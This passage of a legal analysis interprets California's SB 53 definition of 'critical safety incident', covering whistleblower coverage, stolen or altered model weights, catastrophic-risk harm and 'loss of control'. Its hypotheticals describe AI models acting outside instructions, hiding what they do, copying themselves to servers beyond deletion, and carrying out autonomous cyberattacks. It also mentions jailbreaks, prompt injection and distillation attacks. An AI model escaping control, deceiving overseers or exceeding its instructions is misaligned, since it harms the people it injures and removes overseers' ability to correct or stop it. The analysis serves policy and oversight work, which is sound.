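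In the letters the committee quoted, nobody asks for the seven words in the definition's clause on model weights, so it is unclear who proposed them. Winshell (2025) reported in the San Francisco Public Press article *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the law became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. The committee's explanation supports that account for the bill as a whole.

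The sponsors had not publicly asked for a tighter definition. In July, the Secure AI Project and its allies were already describing the incidents as "a tightly defined set". Billen nevertheless urged the committee to pass the September version, calling it an essential step for public safety and innovation. The AI developer Anthropic also supported it, saying the bill would make existing company practices legal duties and stop competitors from abandoning them, though it added that no major legislation is perfect.

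The Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate agreed to the amendments by 29 to 8 the next day.

### The second definition, in the Labor Code

SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" twice. The second definition, in section 1107 of the Labor Code, helps determine which employees have the Act's whistleblower protection, but does not affect what developers must report. The text that FindLaw reproduces defines a "covered employee" as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

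The Labor Code version applies to foundation models, so it has no computing threshold for the model involved. Its provision on model weights also counts damage to or loss of property, as well as death and bodily injury. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* shows that the section also separately defines catastrophic risk for foundation models. The employer must still be a frontier developer, so the chapter doesn't cover a company that has trained only small models.

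A frontier developer might employ a security engineer who guards only the weights of an older model, trained with a tenth of the computing power that would make it a frontier model. The reporting definition would not make her a covered employee, because it concerns frontier models. Under the Labor Code definition, she qualifies if her job includes managing the risk that a theft of those weights leads to injury or property loss, even if no theft has occurred.

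The drafts and a statement by Wiener indicate that the wider scope of section 1107's definition was deliberate, rather than a remnant of the July bill, which used the term "foundation model". In July, section 1107 had no incident definition and took its meaning of catastrophic risk from the Business and Professions Code by cross-reference. When the September amendments limited that code's definitions to frontier models, keeping the cross-reference would have limited whistleblower protection in the same way. The drafters wrote separate definitions instead, and Wiener told the September hearing that the whistleblower protections "do apply to smaller models as well".

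The reference to property damage is harder to explain. It cannot have come from July's clause on model weights, which had no harm requirement. But July's loss-of-control clause, as the committee amended it, used the same phrase, "damage to, or loss of, property". The drafters may have added the harm requirement to the weights clause in two stages, first counting property damage and then removing it from only one of the two codes. They may also have wanted broader coverage for employees. The committee's September analysis does not mention the difference. The difference probably matters little in practice, because people who protect weights from theft are usually trying to prevent all of its consequences.

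### Who counts as a covered employee

The September amendments greatly reduced the number of people with whistleblower protection. The July bill protected anyone who performed services for a large developer. It expressly included corporate officers, and it included contractors, freelancers, board members and unpaid advisers if they worked on catastrophic risk. A separate clause protected outside firms that did such work, along with their staff. The enacted law protects only employees whose own responsibilities include the risk of critical safety incidents. The committee's staff pointed out that third-party auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) have no protection under the Act.

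The protection for reports by these employees also changed. In July, the bill protected employees who had reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities posed a catastrophic risk. The enacted law requires a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" resulting from such a risk, or a violation of the Act. Covered employees who suffer retaliation can sue for damages, an injunction and attorneys' fees, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025).

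Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticized the late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards. The criticism of eligibility is well founded, because a researcher who trains models and happens to see falsified safety tests is not a covered employee unless her job includes managing those risks. Wiener had described eligibility more broadly at the September hearing, saying that someone at an AI lab who sees a danger to public safety should be able to speak up without fear of retribution.

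The Chamber of Commerce and its allies had argued in July for limits, warning that abuse of the protections could damage a company's trade secrets, intellectual property and reputation. They also objected to defining contractors as employees, because this could cause disputes about workers' legal status. They suggested instead a new category of "covered person" that would include both. The September drafters adopted a similar label but left contractors out, so on this point the law is narrower than the associations' suggestion.

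In September the associations argued that California did not need special whistleblower rules for one industry, because existing law already protected people who report violations. This partly answers the criticism. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees who tell the authorities about a suspected violation of law. It would probably cover the researcher if her company had used the falsified tests to mislead the public about catastrophic risk, since SB 53 prohibits that. It would not protect her if she reported a serious danger that broke no law. The working group had warned about this gap in June, noting that a company can take a clear risk, and even break its own safety policy, without doing anything illegal. SB 53 closes this gap only for covered employees.

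## Stolen or altered model weights that lead to injury

An event meets the weights limb of the definition only if someone accesses, modifies or exfiltrates (copies or moves out of the developer's systems) the weights of a frontier model without authorization, and the act "results in death or bodily injury". Most questions under this limb now depend on the injury requirement, which the drafters added in September 2025.

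### What each element requires

SB 53 does not define "unauthorized". The word most naturally means without permission from whoever controls the weights, usually the developer. A hacker plainly lacks that permission. A researcher employed by the developer may be allowed to open the weights at work but not to copy them to a drive at home. Because the definition lists access, modification and exfiltration as alternatives, the unauthorized copying is enough even if the access was authorized. The section on safety frameworks requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights against "internal or external parties", so the Legislature clearly had insiders in mind.

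Insider theft happens at AI companies. In January 2026, a jury convicted a former Google engineer named Ding of economic espionage and stealing AI trade secrets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. But trade secrets include much more than model weights, and stealing design documents does not meet this element.

Weights are the numbers set by training, so this part of the definition does not cover source code, training data or customers' conversations. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms and Major Source Code Leak* (2026) records that in March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed about 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool, Claude Code, through a packaging error. Even if somebody had used that code to hurt a person, this part of the definition would not have applied. It is less clear whether a partial copy of the weights counts, but this may rarely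 matter, because a fragment that nobody can run is unlikely to injure anyone.

Of unauthorized access, modification and exfiltration, only modification can do harm directly. Suppose a hospital uses a frontier model to check drug doses, and a saboteur alters the weights so that the model approves dangerous doses of one drug. If a patient overdoses as a result, the developer has an incident to report, even though the weights never left its servers.

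One injured person is enough, and the injury need not be serious. The definition of catastrophic risk uses "serious injury" and the 24-hour rule uses "serious physical injury", but this category requires only "bodily injury", so a broken finger would qualify. "Bodily" presumably excludes purely psychological harm. The victim does not have to be in California.

### Why a theft alone does not count

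The injury requirement is a poor fit for stolen weights because most of the damage to security is done on the day of the theft, before there is an injury to report under this limb. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that once a developer has released a model's weights for download, nobody can withdraw all the copies. The same is true of stolen weights once the thief has passed them on. According to the report, stolen weights would pose similar risks to released ones, potentially without any of the mitigations, because a thief has no reputation or business to protect. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that the thief could also redistribute a version without safeguards at scale.

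There are decent arguments for waiting until someone is hurt before requiring a report. "Unauthorized access" is a broad phrase that, on its own, would cover an engineer who opened the file a few days after their permission lapsed. Cal OES could have received many such reports and missed a serious one among them. A company can also usually establish a death or injury from records, whereas its lawyers could argue for weeks about whether a theft had made a catastrophe more likely. Finally, Cal OES cannot retrieve stolen weights, and a company that lost them to a foreign intelligence service would presumably call the FBI even if California didn't require a report.

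The test is clear, but the developer is badly placed to apply it. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about both SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act. A developer can see its weights being copied, but the harm happens outside its systems, and the hospital or police force that sees the harm may not know which model was involved. The paper argues for raising the alarm before any harm occurs when three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its consequences. It cites as precedent the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox.

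Their proposed criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response include a short list of events that always do, and weight exfiltration is on it. That goes further than their three conditions justify, since the theft of an outdated model's weights would not make severe harm likely. None of the ten incidents they tested the criteria on was a theft of weights, so the case for early reporting rests more on their reasoning and the smallpox precedent than on the test. It is still a good case. The rule they criticize is the Labor Code version, which includes property damage, and the rule that governs reports is even narrower.

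The worry about too many reports applies mainly to unauthorized access, because exfiltration of a full set of weights is rare and hard to mistake for anything else. The Legislature could have required a report of every such exfiltration and kept the injury condition for access without exfiltration. Cal OES would probably have received very few extra reports.

New York's amended RAISE Act adopts the same definition, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). A developer whose model weights are stolen without any known injury therefore has nothing to report under this part of the definition in New York either.

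The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and none appears to have come to light since. This is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. Some developers have made no public commitments on securing their weights, and the report cites research suggesting that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. SB 53 also would not normally have made a theft public.

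### When a theft "results in" an injury

An injury caused by later misuse of stolen weights must count at least some of the time. Copying a file does not hurt anyone, so any injury comes from what the thief, or somebody who got the copy from the thief, later does with it. A developer might therefore argue that the injury resulted from the misuse and not from the theft. That reading would leave the word "exfiltration" with almost no function, because exfiltration can hardly injure a person in any other way. The Legislature also directed that the act "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes".

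How close the connection between the theft or alteration and the injury has to be is an open question. The act took effect only in January 2026, and no court appears to have interpreted "results in", the phrase it uses for weights. It uses "causing" for loss of control and "materially contribute" for catastrophic risk. Courts often presume that a legislature that changes its words means something different by them, and "results in" sounds stricter than "materially contribute". There is probably no difference between "results in" and "causing". The law firm O'Melveny & Myers used "results in" for both when it summarized the definition in *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025).

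The US Supreme Court interpreted a similar phrase in *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a case about a federal drug law that imposes a longer sentence when a death "results from" the use of a drug the defendant supplied. The Court held that this generally means the death would not have happened without the drug. That is a reasonable first test for SB 53, although the decision does not bind a California court and a rule about prison terms has more reason to be strict than a rule about filing a report.

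Suppose a criminal gang uses a stolen model to find an unknown flaw in a hospital's software and breaks in through it, and a patient dies as a result. The break-in would not have happened without the theft, so the theft resulted in the death. If the gang had instead broken in with a password it bought, and used the stolen model only to write the ransom note, the patient would have died even without the theft, and this part of the definition probably would not apply.

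The case is harder if the gang could have found the same flaw with a model that anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the leading closed models are less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones, so developers could argue fairly often that the gang didn't need the stolen model. This argument seems weak when the gang did not use the other model, but a strict version of the test could accept it.

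Long causal chains are also difficult to judge. A thief might post the weights online, thousands of people might download them, and two years later a stranger might use a copy to hurt somebody. In ordinary injury cases, courts often ask whether the later wrongdoing was foreseeable, and the misuse of a stolen model is very foreseeable. A developer in doubt would do best to report, since the form is short and a large developer that fails to make a required report risks a penalty.

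### A worked example

Suppose that an intruder copies a frontier model's weights and that somebody later uses the copy to attack a hospital.

| Date | Event | Position under the weights limb |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | An intruder copies the weights. The developer notices the same day but knows of no harm. | Nothing to report |
| 1 September | An attack run on the stolen copy shuts down a hospital, and a patient dies because treatment comes too late. | A critical safety incident now exists, but the developer does not know it |
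| 20 September | The developer discovers that the attackers used its stolen model. | The 15 days begin |
| 5 October | | Last day to report to Cal OES |

The state may first learn of the theft seven months after it happened and five weeks after the death. SB 1047 would have required the developer to report the theft by 4 March if it had demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

If the developer learns on 20 September that the same attackers are about to hit another hospital, the 24-hour rule applies as well.

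The result depends heavily on when the developer discovered the incident. A security firm might tell the developer on 10 September that the attack appears to have involved the stolen model. SB 53 does not specify whether a well-founded suspicion counts as "discovering" an incident, so the developer could argue that the 15 days began only when it confirmed the link.

Confirming that stolen or altered weights led to an injury may be difficult. Once attackers run the model on their computers, the developer's logs no longer record what it does. Developers can build identifying behaviors into a model or hide patterns in its weights, but making such marks survive later changes to the model is an unsolved problem, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Attackers who retrain the model to remove its safeguards might also remove the marks that show where it came from.

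The example also shows two gaps in the drafting. The report must give "the date of the critical safety incident", which could be 1 March or 1 September, and a sensible developer would give both. It is also unclear whether there is a second incident if the same copy kills somebody else in November. This part of the definition covers an unauthorized act that results in death or injury, and there has been only one such act. A developer could treat the November death as new information about an incident it has already reported, in which case telling the state would be optional.

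### Access without theft, and copying without access

A developer that deliberately publishes its weights authorizes people to download them, so this part of the definition does not cover harm from an ordinary downloaded copy. But a license can restrict what people do with the weights, as Meta's licenses do for its Llama models. If a frontier model's license forbade users to remove the model's safeguards, and somebody removed them and injured a person, one could argue that this was an unauthorized modification of the weights. The wording does not rule out that reading, though it would be strange to require a developer to report one user's changes to weights it had published. If an employee uploads weights by mistake, strangers who download them do not have the developer's permission, at least if they know about the mistake.

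How much stolen login details matter depends on what the account can access. An employee's account may give access to the storage system that holds the weights, while a customer's account normally only lets its holder send requests to the model and receive answers.

In April 2026, a small group in a private online forum gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's model Claude Mythos. Anthropic had restricted the model to about 40 large technology firms so that they could fix security flaws before attackers exploited them. The group got in through a computer system reserved for Anthropic's outside vendors, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*. It did so on the day Anthropic announced the limited release and then used the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized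 access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). Both accounts describe unauthorized use of the model and mention neither access to its weights nor any injury, so on those facts this part of the definition did not apply. A computer reads the weights whenever someone uses a model, but if that counted as access, every customer would have access to the weights, which is not how the industry uses the phrase.

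Distillation fits this part of the definition less closely, even though it can transfer much of what makes a model valuable. It means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an advisory about "industrial-scale" distillation by Chinese companies. CyberScoop reported that this had been going on since 2024.

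Distillers use a model's answers to train a separate model with its own weights. They may gain access to the original model by fraud, but they don't access its weights, so its developer would have nothing to report under this part of the definition if the distilled model later helped somebody injure a person. Anthropic warns that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, which is much the same danger that stolen weights pose. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping illicit distillation, but its warning is plausible because a company that copies a model's programming skill has no need to copy its refusals. Distilled models are usually less dangerous than stolen ones because they tend to be weaker than the original.

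## Harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes

One part of the definition covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk." A catastrophic risk is the possibility of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The Act does not specify how much of that harm must occur for the risk to have materialized, which makes this part of the definition hard to apply.

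On a strict reading, the risk materializes only when the catastrophe happens, so the harm must pass the 50-person or $1 billion threshold. On a broad reading, the risk materializes when the danger leads to an event, and any harm from that event counts if the event could foreseeably have caused harm above the threshold.

Suppose somebody makes a nerve agent with expert-level help from a model and releases it in a train station. Three people fall ill before the staff clear the building. The developer has a critical safety incident to report on the broad reading, because the attack could have killed hundreds, but not on the strict reading, which requires at least 51 victims.

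### The case for the strict reading

The definition's wording supports the strict reading. A risk that a dam will burst materializes when the dam bursts, and a leak is not enough. A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm above the 50-person or $1 billion threshold, so it is natural to think that the risk has not materialized until the harm exceeds one of them.

The 2025 amendments also give this reading some support. This limb already had its present wording in the 8 July draft (Bennett 2025, *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)*), but the drafters later removed property damage from the loss-of-control limb. On the broad reading, a model that escaped its developer's control and wrecked some equipment could still be reportable as a catastrophic risk that materialized, if the escape could have led to something much worse. That would restore part of the property-damage coverage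 the drafters had removed.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* (2025) lists, among the narrowing changes, limiting some categories of incident to events that "actually result in harm". This is weaker evidence for the narrow reading than it looks, because the broad reading also requires actual harm, though not very much of it.

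### The case for the broad reading

This limb covers harm "resulting from" the materialization of a catastrophic risk, which suggests that the harm is separate from the materialization and caused by it. On the strict reading they are the same thing, because the catastrophe is the harm. The drafters also chose "catastrophic risk", a term for a danger, although SB 1047 had already supplied a term for an outcome, "critical harm". But they needed "catastrophic risk" for the rules on safety frameworks and may have reused it here.

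The Act's purposes are a better argument against the strict reading, since the Legislature directed that the Act be liberally construed to achieve them. The Legislature wrote in its findings that incident reports should help the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. On the strict reading, this part of the definition requires a report only after a disaster that the authorities will already know about. The report would still be useful if they did not know a frontier model was involved, but it would come too late to be a warning.

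The strict reading also weakens the 24-hour rule, which applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents. In the train station example, the developer might discover that the attacker has more of the nerve agent and plans to use it the next day. SB 53 would require the developer to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours on the broad reading, but would not require it to tell anyone on the strict reading.

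The committee's staff seem to have expected early reports. As an example of an incident that a developer must immediately report to law enforcement, they gave "the detection that their model helped develop a bioweapon", which could happen before anyone died or even fell ill. This example goes further than the broad reading and is hard to reconcile with a limb that begins with the word "harm", but the staff clearly weren't picturing more than 50 victims. The same analysis, though, defines catastrophic risks by their outcome, as ones that would kill more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage.

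The strict reading probably fits the statute's wording better, although the broad reading would make a better law. An instruction to construe a statute liberally helps a court choose between meanings the words allow. The phrase "harm resulting from" may allow the broad reading, but a court might hesitate to fine a company for failing to report an event that the text does not clearly cover.

### Which reading others have adopted

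No law firm, scholar or official appears to have directly addressed the choice between readings. Several have paraphrased this part of the definition in ways that suggest one reading, but none argues for it.

Law firms' summaries mostly follow the statute's wording. An alert in the National Law Review refers to "any harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The word "any" fits the broad reading, though it may just be a figure of speech. The law firm Goodwin writes of harm resulting from a catastrophic risk and leaves out "materialization", the word that causes the difficulty. An online explainer, *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, leaves out "harm" and lists "a materialization of catastrophic risks" as one type of incident, which fits the strict reading slightly better.

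CCIA, a technology trade association, compared the law with New York's bill and described California's thresholds in terms of events that cause over 50 casualties or over $1 billion of damage. Like the strict reading, this description treats a catastrophic risk as something that has happened.

Among scholars, Gomez and colleagues come closest to adopting the strict reading. They call the two thresholds "clear trigger points" and argue that they leave a gap for real but moderate harm. Their example is a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm but stays below both thresholds. The gap is certain only on the strict reading, because on the broad reading the developer would first have to consider what other harm the breach could have caused.

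*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* leans toward the opposite reading. It describes New York's adoption of California's definition as a departure from an earlier version tied to thresholds of 100 casualties or $1 billion. This slightly overstates the difference, because the catastrophic-risk part of California's definition still depends on thresholds through the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's definition has the same ambiguity because it copies California's.

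The reporting page of Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* has no guidance on this question. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state concluded the Hugging Face breach did not meet the reporting threshold, but "threshold" could mean either the casualty and damage figures or the whole definition.

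### What "foreseeable" does

In the definition of catastrophic risk, "foreseeable" describes the risk, not the resulting harm. The Act does not specify whose foresight matters, but the word usually has an objective meaning, so a risk is foreseeable if a careful developer would have noticed it, even if nobody did. Harm from such a risk can therefore fall within this part of the definition of a critical safety incident. Harm from a risk that nobody could reasonably have foreseen is excluded, even if hundreds of people die.

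Whether a risk was foreseeable depends on how specifically one describes it. Suppose a model acting on its own attacks a water utility through an unknown flaw in one brand of pump. Nobody could have predicted that the attack would involve that pump, but it was easy to predict that a model with strong hacking skills might attack a utility. The general description fits the Act better, because the definition sorts incidents by broad kinds of conduct and the Legislature's findings name AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as dangers of advanced AI. A developer could hardly argue that a danger named in the statute was unforeseeable.

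The model's conduct has to be of a kind that the definition lists, so a disaster of an entirely new kind would usually fall outside the limb even if it were foreseeable. Foreseeability will therefore probably decide few cases on the strict reading. This is fortunate, because a state that wants to learn about emerging risks gains the most from hearing about those that nobody predicted.

The risk must also be "material". A developer that had estimated from its tests that the chance of a disaster was one in a million might argue, after the disaster, that the risk had been too small to be material. That argument is weak when the possible harm is so large, and the disaster would be some evidence that the estimate was wrong.

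Both words matter more on the broad reading. If the catastrophe never happened, somebody has to judge whether it realistically could have, and the best evidence will often be the developer's own risk assessments. A company whose tests had shown that its model could cripple a power grid would struggle to argue that a smaller attack on one could not have become a catastrophe. A company that had tested less could argue this more easily, which gives developers an unfortunate incentive to test less.

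### Three examples

The table gives the results under this limb alone. It assumes that all the injuries are serious and that none of the exclusions applies.

| Event | What counts toward the threshold | Strict reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model acting without human supervision carries out a cyberattack that costs $1.2 billion, including $300 million of lost share value | $900 million of property damage | Not an incident | An incident if the attack could foreseeably have caused over $1 billion of property damage |
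| An unsupervised model carries out two separate attacks, which injure 30 people each | 30 people in each attack | Neither attack is an incident | Each attack is an incident if it could foreseeably have killed or seriously injured more than 50 people |
| A weapon built with expert-level help from a model kills 40 people | 40 people | Not an incident | Almost certainly an incident |

In the cyberattack example, the Act excludes the $300 million because lost equity value is not damage to property. The remaining $900 million is below the $1 billion threshold. On the broad reading, the developer would probably still have to report the attack, since an attack that destroys $900 million of property could usually have destroyed a little more.

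The exclusion covers only a fall in the value of shares. If the model had stolen $300 million worth of shares from a brokerage, the theft would presumably count as a loss of property. The total would then be $1.2 billion, and the attack would be an incident under both readings.

Lost sales are harder to classify. The 8 July draft counted damage to "rights in money or property", according to Bennett, while the enacted text counts "damage to, or loss of, property". Stolen money is plainly a loss of property, but it is less clear whether income a factory never earned because its computers were down is too. If the $300 million in the example had been lost sales instead of lost share value, the result on the strict reading would depend on that question.

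The two attacks injure 60 people in total, but the harm must arise from "a single incident", so the developer cannot be required to add the injuries together. Even under the broad reading, each attack must qualify by itself, based on the harm it could have caused. An attack on a large hospital's network might therefore qualify, but one that could only have reached a 30-bed clinic would not.

The Act does not define where one incident stops and the next begins, which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* lists as an unsolved problem for AI incident rules generally. If the same model carried out both attacks within an hour, on the same instructions, one could fairly argue that they were one incident with 60 victims. That argument is harder to make when the attacks are weeks apart, because the drafters removed the words "scheme, or course of conduct", which would have fit a campaign of attacks.

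Gomez and colleagues point out that the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, by contrast, requires banks and other financial firms to combine computer incidents that have the same root cause. Under a similar rule, California would count 60 injuries if both attacks exploited the same weakness in the model's safeguards.

The strict reading is hardest to accept in the weapon example. If a frontier model helps somebody kill 40 people, but nobody steals its weights, loses control of it or is deceived by it, the developer has nothing to report under any part of the definition. Deaths and serious injuries count together, so the result changes if the attack also seriously injures 11 survivors.

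Casualty figures also tend to rise over time. If the fifty-first victim dies three weeks after the attack, the attack becomes a reportable incident on that day under the strict reading. The developer may not notice, because it can see its model's conversations but not the hospital's records. Under the broad reading, it would not have to count casualties.

### Property damage and cyberattacks

Only under this limb can property damage make an event reportable when nobody is hurt. The limbs covering model weights and loss of control require an injury or death, and the deception limb depends on risk, regardless of damage.

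The choice between the two readings therefore matters most for cyberattacks, which usually cause losses of money and data but no physical injury. If an unsupervised model stole $800 million from a bank, the theft would not be reportable under this limb on the strict reading, because it would be $200 million below the threshold. The European rules for financial firms use several measures of severity, one of which is a financial impact of more than €100,000, according to Gomez and colleagues. SB 53's figure is roughly ten thousand times as high, although one would expect the European figure to be lower because those rules cover ordinary computer failures as well as attacks.

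On the broad reading, a fairly small attack could qualify. For example, a model might release self-spreading code that locks one company's files and does $2 million of damage before an engineer stops it. If the code could foreseeably have spread to thousands of other companies, the developer would have to report it. Cal OES would learn about dangerous attacks that failed through luck, but it would also have to read reports based on guesses about what might have happened.

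The loss from stolen data is hard to value on either reading. The Act counts intangible property, but a thief who copies a file leaves the owner with the original. Exposing a trade secret should probably count as damaging it, since much of its value lies in being secret. If a frontier model broke into a rival laboratory on its own initiative and copied model weights worth more than $1 billion, the developer of the intruding model might have an incident to report, depending on how much of the weights' value the copying destroyed. If human thieves copied the same weights without a model's help, the theft would not fall under this part of the definition, which requires a frontier model to be involved in the harmful conduct and not merely to be stolen.

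## Loss of control that causes death or injury

SB 53 requires developers to report "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", but it does not define "loss of control". The phrase could describe anything from a scheduling program that moved one appointment without permission to an AI system that nobody can switch off. How much a developer has to report depends on how broadly the phrase is interpreted.

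### What "loss of control" could mean

In the broadest sense, people lose control of a model whenever it acts outside its instructions. SB 1047 came close to this definition in 2024 with its clause on models that autonomously do something other than what a user requested. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published to comply with SB 53, OpenAI also considers a model's potential to take "unsanctioned or unauthorized action" when it grades the risk of loss of control.

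Suppose an engineer tells an agent to test a repair to a factory's software, and the agent installs the repair instead. If a machine then crushes a worker's hand, this is a critical safety incident under the widest meaning of "loss of control". The same is true if a chatbot poisons a user by suggesting a drug dose when it was instructed never to suggest one. Ordinary mistakes are harder to classify. A model that gives a dangerous answer when asked for a safe dose has done what it was asked, but badly. If every instruction includes an unstated order to be correct, then every wrong answer that causes injury is a loss of control, and this part of the definition becomes a general product-safety rule for frontier models.

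More narrowly, loss of control could mean that the people responsible for a model cannot stop or redirect it in time. According to the California State Assembly, a committee's July 2025 amendments to the bill would have made developers disclose whether they "retain the ability to shut down a model" in a critical incident. The enacted rules on transparency reports don't include this requirement. Under this meaning, the factory accident counts if the engineer saw the installation begin and could not halt it. It probably doesn't count if nobody was watching, because failing to look is different from losing control. That reasoning wouldn't apply if the model hid what it was doing.

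The narrowest meaning of loss of control is a lasting loss of the ability to run the model at all. OpenAI describes it as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and xAI's framework (2026) uses the same words. The phrase very probably comes from the safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI's framework also serves as its public summary under the code, and xAI took its list of risks from the same chapter. Loss of control is one of four risks that the code requires providers to assess in every case, according to CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University.

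Neither company requires the loss to be permanent, but an ability that is no longer "reliable" seems to describe an ongoing problem rather than a brief lapse. A model that copied itself to rented servers and kept running after its developer tried to delete it would qualify if someone was killed or injured. xAI mentions speculation about a superintelligent system that escapes its developers and causes widespread harm to the public.

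The "or" in that phrase is ambiguous, though. If losing any one of the three abilities is enough, this meaning covers an agent that ignores orders but that anyone can unplug. It would then include a good deal of ordinary disobedience, provided the disobedience persists.

The middle meaning seems the best fit for the statute. A loss of control does not have to last, since a driver who skids on ice for three seconds has lost control of the car even if she then recovers it. But an unwanted outcome is not enough, because a driver who takes a wrong turn is still in control. One minor injury can satisfy this part of the definition, so it seems unlikely to be meant only for runaway superintelligence. Wiener also had the broader language of SB 1047 available and didn't use it, which is weak evidence that he wanted a narrower test.

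### Is it the same as "evading the control"?

The definition of catastrophic risk uses a phrase similar to "loss of control", namely "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The Legislature's findings suggest that the drafters meant the same thing by both. The findings name hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as dangers of advanced AI, and these roughly match the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk, the third of which is evading control. If the phrases do mean the same thing, the two limbs complement each other, since the catastrophic-risk limb covers an escape that causes a disaster and the loss-of-control limb covers one that injures a single person.

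"Loss of control" and "evading" control are not quite equivalent. If a cloud provider's outage locks a company out of the console it uses to stop an agent, and the agent keeps working and hurts someone, the company has lost control even though the agent evaded nothing. The findings class loss of control with "malfunctions", which fits this case. A model might also evade one restriction for a minute before a monitor shuts it down, though the developer was arguably in control throughout. A court might well give the two phrases different meanings, so a developer cannot safely treat the absence of evasion as a reason not to report.

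The definition of catastrophic risk also specifies whose control matters (the developer's or the user's), while the loss-of-control limb does not. It makes sense to count users here too. Most businesses run frontier models through the developer's servers, and the developer can nearly always cut off a customer's access. If only the developer's control mattered, a customer could be unable to control an agent inside its own systems without the event counting as a loss of control.

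This part of the definition probably doesn't cover jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards. If the user hurts somebody with the result, the developer's rules have failed, but the model is still doing what the user wants. The findings distinguish "malicious uses" from malfunctions, and xAI also treats jailbreaks as malicious use. It is less clear whether the definition covers prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or an email and an agent that reads them follows them. Neither the developer nor the user is directing the agent any longer, so both have arguably lost control of it, even though an attacker has gained it.

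"Control" can also mean possession, so a developer whose weights are stolen has lost control of a copy, but the clause on model weights already covers that theft. The possession meaning might matter after an accidental upload, when the developer could argue that strangers who downloaded the weights did not act without authorization, as that clause requires. This meaning shouldn't apply to a deliberate release, since a company that publishes its weights has chosen to give up control.

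### The injury requirement

As with stolen weights, one minor injury is enough, but the loss of control has to cause it. This part of the definition does not apply if an agent injures someone while following its instructions and only afterwards stops responding to them.

This part of the definition covers only death and bodily injury. An agent could break out of a test environment, copy a million medical records, wipe a company's servers and empty its bank account without creating a reportable incident under it. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face also falls outside it unless somebody was physically hurt, whatever "loss of control" means. The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer, *California's SB 53*, wrongly says that it covers loss of control resulting in "injury or major property damage". The enacted text leaves out property damage, but the July drafts included it, and the explainer may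 reflect those drafts. Damage to a computer system can still lead to an injury that counts. If an agent wipes a pharmacy's records and a patient gets the wrong drug as a result, the patient's reaction to the drug is a bodily injury.

The word "bodily" probably excludes purely psychological harm here too, but psychological harm can lead to physical harm. If a chatbot encourages a user in crisis to hurt himself, contrary to its training, and he does, the injury is bodily, so whether the case qualifies depends on the meaning of loss of control. It fits the widest meaning because the chatbot acted outside its instructions. Unless the developer tried to intervene and failed, the middle meaning probably excludes it, because the developer could have ended the conversation at any time.

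The injury requirement can exclude even very serious losses of control. A developer might discover a copy of its model running on servers it cannot access, and be unable to delete the copy. It would have lost control of that copy, but if nobody had been hurt, it would have nothing to report under this limb, although the deception limb might apply. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* explains that governments need to hear about incidents such as loss of control of an agent so that they can intervene before the incidents become catastrophes. Under this limb, developers would have to report such an incident only after someone had been hurt.

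### How developers' frameworks handle incidents

A company has to interpret the definition before it can decide whether to report an incident. The framework that SB 53 requires of large developers is the natural place to publish that interpretation, but the Act does not require them to explain it, and they have published little about it.

OpenAI describes its process in the most detail. OpenAI (2026) introduced its framework on 28 May as an account of how its practices align with "emerging legal requirements". Staff follow an internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which has a broad scope and its own definitions, "optimized for operational decision-making". They triage and investigate an event before the company analyzes whether any law requires a report. This order is sensible because engineers should not have to interpret the statute while responding to an incident. But the framework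 does not include the plan's definitions or the statute's, so outsiders cannot tell which events OpenAI would report.

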